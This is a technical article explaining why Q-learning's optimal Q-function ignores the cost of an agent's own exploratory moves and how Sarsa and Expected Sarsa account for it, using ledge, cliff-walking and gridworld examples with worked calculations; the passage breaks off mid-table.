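# Why optimal Q-functions ignore exploration risk, and what cautious value functions change

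## Policies, value functions and exploration

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a piece of software, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards the actions that bring in more reward over time. Many methods rely on a Q-function, which scores each action in each situation by the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now. That total depends partly on what the agent does afterwards, and a Q-function can be defined with different assumptions about those later actions.

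A robot is learning to travel along an upstairs corridor to a charging dock, and the shortest route runs past the top of a staircase. (The textbook section *On-Policy Learning* uses a robot near a flight of stairs in the same way.) While learning, the robot sometimes moves in a random direction to find out what happens. It could estimate what the route is worth if it makes no random moves, or what the route is worth with those moves included. Both quantities have exact definitions, which differ in a single operation.

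### The decision problem

The corridor floor is a grid of square tiles. The robot's **state** is the tile it stands on, and its **actions** are one-tile moves north, south, east and west. After each action it receives a **reward**, which is a single number. In this example, the reward is +20 for reaching the dock, −20 for going over the top stair, and −1 for any other move. Reaching the dock or going over the stair ends the attempt, which is called an episode.

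The **return** is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, with later rewards shrunk by a **discount factor** γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

```
G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …
```

A discount factor below 1 keeps the sum finite when the task has no end, and it favours reaching the goal sooner. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a technical overview of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step, so γ = 0.95 suits an interaction expected to last about 20 steps.

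A **policy**, written π, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. "Always go east" is a policy. A policy can also include random moves, as in "go east nine times in ten, and otherwise pick a direction at random".

A **Markov decision process** consists of the states, the actions, the expected rewards r(s, a) and the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Whether this holds depends on how the designer describes the state. For example, if the robot skids after a fast approach, the state must include its speed as well as its tile.

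### Two Bellman equations

The value of a policy π in a state s, V^π(s), is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. The policy's Q-function, Q^π(s, a), is the expected return of an agent that starts in s, takes action a, and follows π from then on. The action a can be one that π would never take. This makes Q-functions useful for improving a policy, because they let us compare the policy's own action with a one-time departure from it.

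An optimal policy has a value at least as high as every other policy's in every state. Any Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has at least one deterministic optimal policy, so an agent that already had this policy would gain nothing by adding random moves. All optimal policies share one Q-function, the **optimal Q-function** Q*, which gives the expected return of an action if all later actions are optimal. An agent that has Q* can act optimally without a map of the corridor by always taking the **greedy action**, the one with the highest Q-value in its current state.

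Both Q-functions satisfy a recursive equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, which ties the value of an action to the values of the actions that can come next:

```
Policy π:   Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) [ Σ_a′ π(a′|s′) Q^π(s′,a′) ]

Optimal:    Q*(s,a)  = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) [ max_a′ Q*(s′,a′) ]
```

The symbol Σ stands for a sum over all the possibilities. Both lines add the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the states that might come next. They differ only inside the square brackets, where the first line averages over the policy's next action, weighting each action by its probability, while the second takes the single best action. Chance in the environment enters both lines in the same way. If a tile is slippery and the robot slides one time in twenty, both Q-functions account for the slide, but only the first accounts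 for randomness in the agent's own choices.

*Reinforcement Learning* describes a vertical strip of five squares in which the agent can move up or down. Both end squares finish the episode, and the only reward is 1, for entering the bottom one. For an agent in the middle square with γ = 0.9, the table gives the value of each first move, both when every later move is the best available and when the agent tosses a fair coin for each. The figures come from solving the two equations above.

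| First move from the middle square | Best moves afterwards (Q*) | Coin-toss moves afterwards (Q^π) |
|---|---|---|
| Down, towards the reward | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Up, away from the reward | 0.73 | 0.15 |

In the Q* column, a first move in the wrong direction lowers the value only a little, because the agent turns round at once and arrives two steps late (0.9³ is about 0.73). In the coin-toss column, the same move lowers the value much more, because the agent is now next to the top exit, which gives no reward, and has an even chance of leaving through it. Without discounting, both entries under Q* would equal 1, so the optimal Q-function would no longer favour either direction.

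### Exploration

If the robot knew the transition probabilities and rewards, a computer could solve either equation directly. Usually it knows neither and must collect its own data. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the resulting dilemma. An agent that visits only a small part of its environment learns only about that part and makes poor decisions, but an agent that spends its time in unfamiliar places passes up reward. Suppose the robot first reaches the dock by a long detour. Its value estimates along the detour rise, so the greedy action leads back to it, and a robot that always acts greedily may never try the shorter route. To find that route, the robot must sometimes take actions that its current estimates rank lower.

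The simplest remedy is **epsilon-greedy exploration**. With probability ε (epsilon) the agent picks an action uniformly at random, and otherwise it takes the greedy action. The random draw can also pick the greedy action, so with n actions the greedy one has probability 1 − ε + ε/n and each of the others has ε/n. For the robot, with four directions and ε = 0.1, the greedy direction has probability 92.5% and each of the others 2.5%. As Amin and colleagues note, the method stores no extra data, has one number to tune, and given unlimited time tries every action in every state again and again. An agent with a fixed ε never settles permanently on the best action, so designers often shrink ε as learning goes on. Another variant repeats each random action for several steps, which takes the agent further from familiar states than single random steps would.

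**Softmax exploration**, also called Boltzmann exploration, makes the probability of an action depend on its estimated value:

```
π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/τ)
```

The temperature τ (tau) sets how random the choice is. At a very high temperature all actions are about equally likely, and as it falls towards zero the choice becomes greedy. Suppose the robot's estimates on some tile are 10 for east, 6 for north, 3 for west and −20 for south, where the stairs are. At τ = 4 it goes east 65% of the time, north 24% and west 11%, and it goes south about once in 2,800 choices. Epsilon-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1 would send it south once in 40 choices, as often as north or west. Softmax can favour north and west over south only once the estimates are roughly right. Early in learning, when all four estimates are close to their starting values, it picks almost uniformly.

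Neither scheme extends easily to actions that vary continuously, such as a steering angle. The usual choice for these is **Gaussian-noise exploration**, in which the policy computes an angle and the agent adds a random number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The executed action is a = μ(s) + noise, where μ(s) is the policy's choice in state s. The curve's standard deviation σ (sigma) controls how much the agent explores, as ε does in epsilon-greedy exploration. With σ = 5 degrees, about two thirds of the executed angles fall within 5 degrees of the intended one, and about 95% within 10. Unlike epsilon-greedy exploration, Gaussian noise changes nearly every action slightly and very few by a large amount.

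All of these methods choose actions partly at random, without working out where the agent most needs information. Amin and colleagues also cover a large family of directed methods, many of which give the agent a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. The random methods matter here because they make an agent take actions that are worse by its own estimates.

### Learning from a later estimate

The most obvious way to estimate a policy's value from experience is to run the policy many times and average the returns. This works, but returns vary a lot between runs because each is a sum of many random rewards, and the agent cannot update its estimate until an episode ends. **Temporal-difference learning** avoids the wait by correcting an estimate with a later one. Suppose the robot leaves a tile predicting that it will reach the dock in 30 seconds, and 10 seconds later predicts another 25. The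 second prediction uses more recent information and implies that the first should have been closer to 35 seconds. The robot can make that correction immediately, before it reaches the dock.

For state values the rule is:

```
V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]
```

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the state just reached. The target is r + γV(s′), the whole bracket is the temporal-difference error, and the step size α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the target. The target is still partly a guess, but it includes one real reward that the old estimate lacked. Over many updates, information about the dock spreads back along the corridor one tile at a time.

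Christopher Watkins applied this idea to the optimal Q-function in a 1989 Cambridge thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*. The resulting algorithm, **Q-learning**, updates its table of estimates after every step:

```
Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]
```

The target has the same form as the right-hand side of the optimal Bellman equation, with one observed reward and one observed next state in place of the averages. For a single update, let the robot move east from a tile where its estimate for going east is 4. It receives −1 and arrives on the tile from the softmax example, with estimates of 10, 6, 3 and −20. With γ = 0.9 the target is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so the error is 8 − 4 = 4. With α = 0.25 the estimate rises by 1, from 4 to 5. The 6, the 3 and the −20 play no part in the calculation. Nor does the robot's next move: whether it goes on east or makes a random move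 in some other direction, the estimate for the move it has just completed becomes 5. (Sarsa, a rule that a later section treats in full, replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent actually takes next.)

Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that Q-learning's estimates converge to Q* with probability 1, provided that rewards are bounded, step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The theorem also requires a table with a separate entry for each state and action. Watkins had already shown that the estimates can fail to converge with other representations.

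Watkins and Dayan's proof that Q-learning converges helps explain why the values it reaches in the limit don't depend on how the agent explores. They imagine writing each step of experience on a card and playing a game with the deck. To take an action in a state, the player searches down from the top for a card that matches both, accepts or rejects each match by tossing a biased coin, and moves to the next state recorded on the accepted card. The Q-values after n steps are exactly the optimal values of this game, and the game increasingly resembles the real environment as the deck grows. Each card records a state, an action, a reward, a next state and a step size, but not the action the agent took next.

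### Behaviour policy and target policy

Q-learning therefore involves two policies. The **behaviour policy** is the one the agent follows while learning, including its exploratory actions. For the robot, this might be epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1. The **target policy** is the one whose value the learning rule estimates. In Q-learning, this is the greedy policy, which makes no random moves. A method is **off-policy** if its target policy differs from its behaviour policy, and **on-policy** if it estimates the value of the behaviour policy.

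Singh and colleagues distinguish off-policy algorithms, which may update their estimates using hypothetical actions the agent did not execute, from on-policy algorithms, which learn strictly from the experience of executing their policy. They point out that off-policy methods can therefore, at least in principle, treat exploration and control separately. A convergence proof for an on-policy method has to specify more about how the agent explores, because the learned values depend on it. *On-Policy Learning* notes that an off-policy learner can find the optimal policy even while acting entirely at random, provided it explores enough.

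In these terms, the staircase question is which policy the robot's Q-function should describe. Q* leaves out the robot's random moves. The **behaviour-policy Q-function**, which is Q^π with the behaviour policy as π, includes them at the rate the robot makes them. With epsilon-greedy exploration, the difference between the two depends on ε and disappears when ε reaches zero and the robot acts optimally.

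## What the optimal Q-function leaves out

Q* accounts for a slippery floor but not for the robot's own later exploratory moves. On a tile beside the stairs, the entry for going south is very low, so Q* gives an agent enough information to avoid the stairs on its next move. The omission affects the tile before that one, because the value of arriving beside the stairs depends only on the best next action, and the low entry for south does not reduce it. The tile beside the stairs therefore has the same value as one equally far from the dock with no stairs nearby.

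Q* gives the correct values for an agent that never explores. If a robot learns in a simulator and its designers switch exploration off before it enters a real building, the robot should use these values there. Q* causes problems when an agent that still makes random moves uses it to decide where to go.

### The ledge and the detour

In a small example, a robot stands at a fork, and its goal is 10 steps away along a narrow ledge or 12 steps away by a safe detour. Each step has a penalty of 1, except a fall, which has a penalty of 100 and ends the episode. There is no discounting. On every ledge tile, one of the four actions takes the robot over the edge and the other three move it one step forward. On the detour, all four move it forward. To keep the arithmetic simple, the robot chooses its route at the fork without randomness and explores only after that.

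Without exploration, the return is −10 along the ledge and −12 along the detour. These are the Q* values at the fork, so the greedy choice is the ledge.

Now let the robot explore with ε = 0.1. On each ledge step it draws a random action one time in ten, and one draw in four is the fatal one, so the chance of a fall is 0.025 per step. An attempted step costs 0.975 × 1 + 0.025 × 100 = 3.475 on average. Because a fall ends the trip, the robot attempts fewer than 10 steps on average: the expected number is 1 + 0.975 + … + 0.975⁹, or about 8.95. The product of the two is the expected cost:

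```
ledge cost = 3.475 × (1 − 0.975¹⁰) / 0.025
           = (1 − 0.975¹⁰) × (100 + 39)  ≈  31.1
```

The detour still costs 12, because a random action does no harm there. The same calculation for other exploration rates gives the following figures.

| ε | Chance of a fall per ledge trip | Expected cost of the ledge | Cost of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10.0 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 2.5% | 12.3 | 12 |
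| 0.05 | 11.8% | 21.2 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 22.4% | 31.1 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 40.1% | 47.8 | 12 |

The detour becomes the better route once ε exceeds about 0.0085, or one random draw in roughly 117 steps. At that rate, a robot on the ledge falls on about one trip in 47, which is enough to cancel the benefit of the two steps it saves. Q* is the same in every row of the table.

The amount of exploration needed to change which action is better varies considerably between problems. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives a three-state example with two actions, l and r, and γ = 0.9. In the state where the choice matters, r is worth 75.8 without exploration and l is worth 74.9. But r leads towards a state in which one of the actions is penalised, so if half of all actions are exploratory, r falls to 58.6 and l to 58.8, making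 l the better choice. In a small grid in *On-Policy Learning*, the better choice changes at a lower exploration rate. Under Q*, going up from the start is worth 23.28 and going right is worth 19.48. When the values include 10% exploration, up is still better, by 13.95 to 13.04, but at 20% right is better, by 9.27 to 7.90.

### The size of the omission

We can calculate exactly how much value Q* leaves out, in any Markov decision process and for any behaviour policy. Write b for the behaviour policy. The quantity of interest is V*(s) − V^b(s), the optimal value of a state minus the value the agent actually gets from it. Adding and subtracting Q*(s, a), where a is the action that b picks, splits this difference in two:

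```
V*(s) − V^b(s) = E[ V*(s) − Q*(s,a) ] + E[ Q*(s,a) − Q^b(s,a) ]
```

E is the average over b's choice of action. The term V*(s) − Q*(s, a) is the loss from taking action a once and behaving optimally afterwards. It is zero for a best action and positive for any other. In the remaining term, both Q-functions begin with the same action, so they share the same immediate reward and the same probabilities for the next state s′. They differ only in what follows, so the term equals γ times the average of V*(s′) − V^b(s′).

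That is the original difference again, one step later. Splitting it in the same way at s′, then at the state after that, and so on, leaves only the one-action losses:

```
V*(s₀) − V^b(s₀) = E_b[ Σ_t γᵗ ( V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t,a_t) ) ]
```

E_b is now the average over the paths the agent takes when following b. *Regret-Optimal Q-Learning with Low Cost for Single-Agent and Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes out this unrolling for a fixed number of undiscounted steps. When episodes never end, a discount factor below 1 shrinks the leftover difference towards zero.

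The equation is a special case of the performance-difference lemma, which relates the values of any two policies. The usual reference is Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002), though *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also credits Ronald Howard's 1960 work. Kakade and Langford multiply all values by 1 − γ, which can confuse readers comparing formulas. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) has a short proof for values on the scale used here.

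The identity is exact. Each loss in the sum comes from Q*, so Q* measures how bad each mistake would be. But how often the agent makes each mistake, and in which states, depends on b, and Q* contains no information about b.

For epsilon-greedy exploration the sum becomes simpler. Suppose the agent is epsilon-greedy on Q* itself. With probability 1 − ε it takes a best action and loses nothing. With probability ε it draws an action uniformly from the n available, and its average loss is then the **exploration loss** L(s):

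```
L(s) = V*(s) − (1/n) Σ_a Q*(s,a)

V*(s₀) − V^b(s₀) = ε × E_b[ Σ_t γᵗ L(s_t) ]
```

*Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* (Shani, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines L(s) as the value lost by acting once at random in state s and optimally afterwards. The definition covers any exploratory policy, uniform or not, and the paper later uses it to bound the performance of agents that plan for their own exploration. A small L(s) means the agent can recover from a random action, while a large L(s) means the damage is permanent, as in the paper's example of falling off a cliff.

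On an open floor with the goal straight ahead and a penalty of 1 per step, a move in any of the three wrong directions adds two steps, one for the move itself and one to make up the lost ground. The average loss over the four directions is L = 1.5. On the first ledge tile, three actions lose nothing, and the fatal one brings a penalty of 100 instead of the 10 for the rest of the walk, so L is the average of 0, 0, 0 and 90, which is 22.5. On the last ledge tile only one step remains, so the fatal action loses 99 and L is 24.75. A random action on the ledge therefore loses at least 15 times as much on average as one on the open floor, but the value of each place under Q* does not reflect this difference.

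The identity should reproduce the gap between the ledge's cost with and without exploration. The robot is still on the ledge after t steps with probability 0.975ᵗ, and the fatal action would then lose 90 + t:

```
Σ_{t=0..9}  0.975ᵗ × 0.025 × (90 + t)  ≈  21.1
```

This matches 31.1 − 10. A robot that takes the detour also falls short of V*, but its only loss is a term of 2 for choosing the longer route at the fork. The identity counts deliberate and accidental departures in the same way, and for a robot with ε = 0.1, the deliberate one adds about a tenth as much loss as the accidental ones combined.

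The omission does not grow in proportion to ε, because ε affects the path as well as multiplying the sum. Doubling ε from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the gap on the ledge from 21.1 to 37.8, which is less than double, because more trips end early and leave fewer steps on which to fall. In other problems, the effect on the path can make the gap grow faster than ε. For example, a robot that walks one tile back from an edge has a small L(s) because it can recover from any single random move, but two random moves toward the edge would take it over. L(s) at the robot's current tile does not include that danger, which enters the sum through the chance that the path reaches the edge tile, where L(s) is large.

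### A gust or a random choice

Replacing all the robot's random exploration with wind shows what kind of thing Q* omits. On each ledge step, with probability 0.1, a gust now moves the robot in a direction drawn uniformly from the four, regardless of the action it chose. Its movements on the ledge have the same distribution as before, with the same chance of a fall at each step.

The gust changes Q* because it is part of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), over which the optimal Bellman equation averages. At the fork, the ledge is now worth −31.1 and the detour is still worth −12, so the greedy choice is the detour.

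The textbook chapter *Monte Carlo Methods* uses the same device in a proof. It describes a new environment that behaves like the old one with probability 1 − ε and otherwise replaces the agent's action with one picked uniformly at random. The best that any policy can achieve in the new environment equals the best that a policy can achieve in the old one if it must give every action a probability of at least ε/n. With Ṽ for the optimal value in the new environment, the Bellman equation becomes:

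```
q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) Ṽ(s′)

Ṽ(s)   = (1 − ε) max_a q(s,a)  +  ε × (1/n) Σ_a q(s,a)
```

The second line weights the value of the best action by 1 − ε and the plain average of all the actions' values by ε. The ordinary optimal equation includes only the value of the best action.

The robot has the same prospects on every tile in both worlds, but a Q-value means something different in each. In the calm world, it is the value of an action the robot actually carries out. On the last ledge tile, stepping forward is worth −1 and stepping off is worth −100. In the gusty world, it is the value of an attempt, which the wind may override. Trying to step forward from the same tile is worth −3.475, and trying to step off is worth about −92.6 because the wind occasionally prevents the fall. The actions on this tile rank in the same order in both worlds.

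Whether a learning agent treats a slip as part of the environment, like a gust of wind, or as its own choice depends on which action it records. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study decision processes in which something alters the agent's chosen action before it takes effect, such as exploration noise, a damaged motor or a human supervisor. They prove that the alteration does not affect the solution of the optimal Bellman equation, because the rule that alters actions does not appear in the equation. This result applies when the agent records the action that was carried out. Suppose the robot means to step forward, but a random draw sends it over the edge. If it records "stepped off, fell", Q-learning lowers the value of stepping off. If it instead records "tried to step forward, fell", Q-learning lowers the value of stepping forward,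 and later updates carry that lower value back along the ledge to the fork.

A task in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this distinction. An agent earns 50 for reaching a gold coin and loses 1 per time step. A flask of whisky on the way gives it 5 more, but drinking raises its exploration rate to 0.9, so it moves mostly at random and takes much longer to reach the coin. Under Q*, the whisky is worth drinking, because Q* is calculated as if the agent could collect the 5 and then walk straight to the gold. Leike and colleagues write that off-policy algorithms learn the best policy "if it could be followed". Their Q-learning agent drank the whisky, while a version that used Sarsa's update avoided it. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would also avoid it if the designer treated the drunken moves as part of the environment, by recording the action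 the agent chose before the whisky altered it.

One setting in that experiment shows where the omission enters the learning rule. Leike and colleagues used Rainbow, a neural-network descendant of Q-learning that can add up several real rewards before it applies the maximum. They restricted it to one reward, so the learning target replaced everything after the first move with the best case. They report that with three rewards, the agent quickly learns to avoid the whisky. A three-step target includes rewards that the agent collected while staggering, so some of its own randomness gets into the estimate.

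Where to record a slip is partly the designer's decision, but one reason to treat gusts and exploration differently is that wind continues after training, whereas exploration stops when the designer sets ε to zero. If the robot will eventually walk the ledge without random moves, the ledge will then be worth −10, and a value of −31.1 would send it on a needless detour for as long as it operates. The value of −10 is a problem only while the robot still explores, which some systems do for a short training run and others do for as long as they operate.

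### Why more training does not help

Suppose the robot runs Q-learning with ε fixed at 0.1, and has tried both routes often enough for its estimates to settle near Q*. Because the estimates are accurate, the greedy choice at the fork is now the ledge, where random actions do the most damage. The robot repeatedly takes the ledge, and 22.4% of those trips end in a fall.

The robot can fall ten thousand times without changing its choice at the fork, because its estimates already include the penalty for falling. After a fall, Q-learning compares the −100 it has just received with its entry for stepping off that tile, which is already −100, so the error is zero. The entry for the move that brought the robot to the tile does not change either, because its target uses the value of the best next action, which is to carry on.

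Poor estimates can even protect the robot. If a half-trained robot wrongly estimates that the ledge route takes 13 steps, it will take the detour, at a cost of 12 per trip. Once more experience corrects the estimate, the robot switches to the ledge and its average cost rises to 31.1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same pattern in the cliff-walking problem, a standard test covered in a later section. The agent falls during learning even though its Q-values reflect the optimal route.

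Regret is the total amount by which an agent falls short of optimal behaviour over its whole history. By the identity, it equals the expected sum of the agent's one-action losses. On the ledge with ε = 0.1, it grows by 21.1 per trip without limit. *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (Haußmann, Çelikok and Kandemir, 2026) makes the same point about a method that learns Q* in batches. As long as exploration has a fixed minimum, the regret of the policy that collects the data grows in proportion to the amount of data, however good the estimates become.

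The falls also slow learning. Shani and colleagues observe that an agent that keeps close to a cliff while exploring misses experience it needs because falls cut its attempts short. The effect is mild on a 10-step ledge, where 78% of trips reach the end. On a 100-step ledge with the same chance of falling at each step, only about 8% would, and the robot would learn very slowly about anything on the far side.

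Reducing ε over time makes the omission matter less, and once ε is below 0.0085 the ledge is the better route. Whether training reaches that point depends on the schedule. In most of their tasks, Leike and colleagues lowered Rainbow's ε linearly from 1.0 to 0.01 over 900,000 of one million steps. Because ε stays above 0.0085 on that schedule, a robot would do better taking the detour throughout training, but once its estimates were accurate it would choose the ledge every time.

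### Errors of estimation

Everything so far holds for perfect values. Real learners have imperfect values because they have seen too little data, their neural networks cannot represent every value exactly, and taking a maximum over noisy estimates tends to push values up (a later section returns to this problem). These errors can also lead an agent into danger, and it is easy to blame the wrong cause when that happens.

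*A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (Nanda and Chen, 2025) bounds two distances separately. It analyses Q-learning in an agent that mixes a uniform policy, with weight ε, and a softmax policy based on its current estimates, so each of the n actions always has a probability of at least ε/n. The first bound is on the distance between the agent's estimate and Q*. The number of samples needed to bring this error down to ξ on average grows roughly as 1/ξ², so ten times the accuracy takes about a hundred times the data. The second bound is on the distance between Q* and the true Q-function of the policy the agent is following at the time. On a problem like the ledge, data alone cannot bring this distance to zero while ε stays fixed, because the agent keeps taking random actions.

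A designer can measure estimation error and the loss from exploration separately by running the same greedy policy with exploration off and then on. Suppose the robot's estimate for the ledge is −8. With exploration off, its average return is −10, so the estimate is too high by 2, and more data or a better learning method can remove that error. With exploration on at ε = 0.1, the average return falls to −31.1. This further loss of 21.1 would occur even if the estimate were exactly right. To remove it, the designer has to change how much the robot explores, where it explores, or which policy its Q-function describes.

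## Sarsa and Expected Sarsa: learning the value of the policy actually followed

A designer can change which policy the Q-function describes by altering one term of Q-learning's update. Instead of the highest estimate in the next state, the target uses the estimate for the action the agent takes there, random or not:

```
Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]
```

The agent chooses its next action a′, updates the value of the previous action, and then carries out a′. The update uses the state, action, reward, next state and next action, whose initials spell **Sarsa**. Rummery and Niranjan (1994) introduced the rule as "Modified Connectionist Q-Learning", and Richard Sutton gave it the shorter name two years later. Rummery and Niranjan wanted to train neural networks on continuous sensor readings, which a table cannot hold. They tested several update rules on a simulated robot that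 had to reach a goal among obstacles, and found the new rule more robust than the standard Q-learning update.

The argument about exploration appeared in the same year. John (1994), in *When the Best Move Isn't Optimal*, a one-page conference abstract, pointed out that the move Q-learning ranks highest may be the wrong one for an agent that goes on exploring. Singh and colleagues cite John as an early source for this observation. John also proposed averaging over the next action instead of using the single action taken, which gives the rule now known as **Expected Sarsa**:

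```
Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ Σ_b π(b|s′) Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a) ]
```

The sum runs over all actions b available in s′ and weights each by its probability under the policy π. The target is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for π, with one observed reward and one observed next state in place of the averages. John's version attracted little notice. Van Seijen, van Hasselt and colleagues later arrived at the same rule independently in *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Expected Sarsa* (2009) and proved that it converges under the same conditions as Sarsa.

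### One transition, three updates

In the earlier Q-learning example, the robot received −1 for moving east, and its estimate for that move rose from 4 to 5. With the same γ = 0.9 and α = 0.25, and with ε = 0.1, the three rules give these results:

| Rule | Value used for the next tile | Target | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | 8.00 | 5.00 |
| Sarsa, if the next move is east (92.5%) | 10 | 8.00 | 5.00 |
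| Sarsa, if it is north (2.5%) | 6 | 4.40 | 4.10 |
| Sarsa, if it is west (2.5%) | 3 | 1.70 | 3.43 |
| Sarsa, if it is south (2.5%) | −20 | −19.00 | −1.75 |
| Expected Sarsa | 8.975 | 7.08 | 4.77 |

Sarsa usually makes the same update as Q-learning. One time in 40, the robot samples the move towards the stairs, and the estimate for the previous move drops from 4 to −1.75. The average of Sarsa's four possible results, weighted by their probabilities, is 4.77, which is the result Expected Sarsa gives every time.

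Sarsa's values include the risk of falling, so falls affect the robot's choice of route. Q-learning values the move onto the last tile of the ledge at −2. Sarsa's value for it settles at −1 − 3.475 = −4.475, because the next action is fatal one time in 40. Even after the estimate has settled, a safe next action puts the target 2.475 above it and a fatal one puts the target 96.525 below. These errors cancel on average because there are 39 safe actions for every fatal one.

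Each earlier tile's value drops because the next tile's value has dropped and because the agent might fall from the tile itself. Once these penalties have propagated back to the fork, Sarsa's estimates are −31.1 for the ledge and −12 for the detour, so the greedy choice is the detour. Q-learning's estimates from the same experience are −10 and −12, which make the ledge the greedy choice.

### Why averaging lowers the variance

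Sarsa and Expected Sarsa have the same target on average, given the same current estimates, but Sarsa's target varies more. The difference is the spread that comes from drawing the next action:

```
Var(Sarsa target) = Var(Expected Sarsa target) + γ² E[ Var_a′ Q(s′,a′) ]
```

The first term on the right contains the randomness in the reward and the next state. Expected Sarsa cannot remove it because the agent does not know their probabilities. The agent does know its own policy, so it can calculate the average over actions exactly instead of estimating it from samples.

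In the robot's transition, the four possible next values have a variance of 23.1. Multiplying by 0.81 gives Sarsa's target a variance of 18.7, or a standard deviation of 4.3. The estimate is only 3.1 below the average target, so the noise in one update is larger than the correction needed.

A small step size averages out this noise but slows learning. If the estimates on the next tile stay fixed, the variance of an estimate with a constant step size α settles at α/(2 − α) times the variance of its target. Here, the standard deviation is 1.0 at α = 0.1, 2.5 at α = 0.5 and 4.3 at α = 1. Under Expected Sarsa, the standard deviation is zero at every step size because the reward and next state are always the same. Van Seijen and colleagues point out that in any deterministic environment the agent can therefore use α = 1, which replaces the old estimate completely at each update.

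*Implicit Q-Learning and SARSA* (2026) addresses the sensitivity to step size in another way. An implicit update has the new estimate on both sides, as in Q_new = Q + α(target − Q_new). For a table, solving for Q_new gives an ordinary update with step size α/(1 + α), so setting α to 1 gives an effective step of 0.5. This limits the damage from a badly chosen α, but Sarsa's target still contains the noise from the next action.

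Expected Sarsa takes little extra computation with four actions. With a continuous steering angle, the sum becomes an integral, which a program usually has to approximate. The rule needs the probabilities π(b|s′), which can come from a policy other than the one that collected the data. For example, a robot could explore with ε = 0.3 during training while learning the values of a policy with ε = 0.05. If π is greedy, the sum has only one term and the rule is exactly Q-learning.

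### Cliff walking

The best-known comparison of Q-learning and Sarsa uses a grid 12 tiles wide and 4 high. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, the goal is in the bottom-right corner, and the ten tiles between them are a cliff. Each ordinary move has a reward of −1. Stepping into the cliff has a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The episode continues until the agent reaches the goal. Moves are deterministic, rewards are not discounted, and both agents explore with ε = 0.1.

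Q-learning learns the shortest route, which goes up one row, along the edge of the cliff, and down to the goal in 13 moves. Sarsa learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid, which takes 17 moves if it follows the top row. Without exploration, Q-learning's route would therefore earn 4 more reward per episode. But while the agents are learning, Sarsa's total reward per episode levels off at around −25 and Q-learning's at around −50.

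A rough calculation accounts for Q-learning's result. On the edge route, the agent makes 11 moves from tiles next to the cliff, including the start, and each has a 2.5% chance of ending in a fall. About 24% of attempts therefore fail, or roughly one fall for every three episodes. Falls subtract about 32 points per episode, and the route's 13 moves, together with the steps wasted on failed attempts and random moves, bring the total loss to nearly 50. Sarsa's agent still risks a fall on its first move, since the start tile touches the cliff, but after that it is mostly too far from the cliff for a single bad action to cause a fall.

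Exploration reduces performance much less where mistakes do little harm. In another standard grid, a steady crosswind pushes the agent sideways but there is no cliff. Sarsa with ε = 0.1 finds the shortest route, which takes 15 moves, but exploration raises the average episode length to about 17.

Van Seijen and colleagues ran all three rules on the cliff with step sizes from 0.1 to 1. They measured the average return over the first 100 episodes (50,000 runs) and over 100,000 episodes (10 runs). Expected Sarsa did better than both other rules at every step size. Over the first 100 episodes, it did best at α = 1, as the variance argument predicts for a deterministic grid.

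Over 100,000 episodes, Sarsa came close to Expected Sarsa only at a small step size, α = 0.1. At large step sizes, its average return over the full run was lower than over the first 100 episodes. Van Seijen and colleagues report that its Q-values diverged, so the policy improved at first and then got worse. Sarsa estimates a more useful quantity than Q-learning for an agent that is still exploring, but a large step size can make that estimate too noisy to use.

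Over the first 100 episodes, Q-learning also did best with a step size below 1. This surprised the researchers because its updates have no randomness on this grid. They explain that Q-learning first finds routes away from the cliff, then shortens them by moving closer to the edge. A slightly smaller step size delays this and so reduces falls. The same effect keeps the robot in the ledge example on the safe detour when its estimate of the ledge is poor.

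Van Seijen and colleagues also varied the randomness of the environment and of the policy. The variance formula implies that averaging over actions should help most when the policy is very random and the environment is not, since in a very random environment the noise that Expected Sarsa removes is a small part of the total. Their results on windy grids match this prediction.

Cliff walking favours Sarsa because a fall brings a reward of −100, while the safe route takes only four more moves than the edge route. The experiment also keeps ε fixed throughout. If ε shrinks gradually towards zero, both agents end up on the edge route. A later section covers cliff walking with an adversary that chooses some of the agent's actions.

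### How exploration changes the better choice

In the small grid from *On-Policy Learning*, the agent first chooses between going up and going right. The published values also cover two later states, s2 and s4. In s2, the agent can go up normally or carefully.

| Values learned by | Start: right | Start: up | s2: up carefully | s2: up | s4: left |
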